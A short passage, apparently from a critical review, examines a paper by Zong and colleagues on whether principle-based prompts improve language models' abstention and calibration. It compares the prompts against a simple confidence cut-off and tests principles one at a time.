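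Zong and colleagues also asked GPT-5 mini for its confidence without any points or principles, then kept the 56.4% of its answers in which it was most confident. Per 100 questions, this simple cut-off gave 38.2 right answers and 18.2 wrong ones, which was more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the full prompt gave. The full prompt did beat the cut-off for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and, by a wide margin, for Llama 3 8B. The paper's headline figure, a 28.7% improvement in the quality of abstention, is the average of an 8% fall for GPT-5 mini, a 16% rise for Gemini and a 78% rise for Llama.

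It is unclear whether the content of the principles matters much. Without any principles, 41.8% of the answers GPT-5 mini gave were wrong. Used alone, the principle about respect and humility reduced this to 37.9%, and the one about evidence reduced it to 36.5%. But "Honor reason, clarity, and understanding", which isn't about doubt, also reduced it, to 38.3%. All five together reduced it to 35.5%. Testing equally solemn principles about another subject as a control would show how much of the effect comes from tone. The model's confidence in the answers it gave was about as well calibrated with the principles (ECE 0.147) as without them (0.149).
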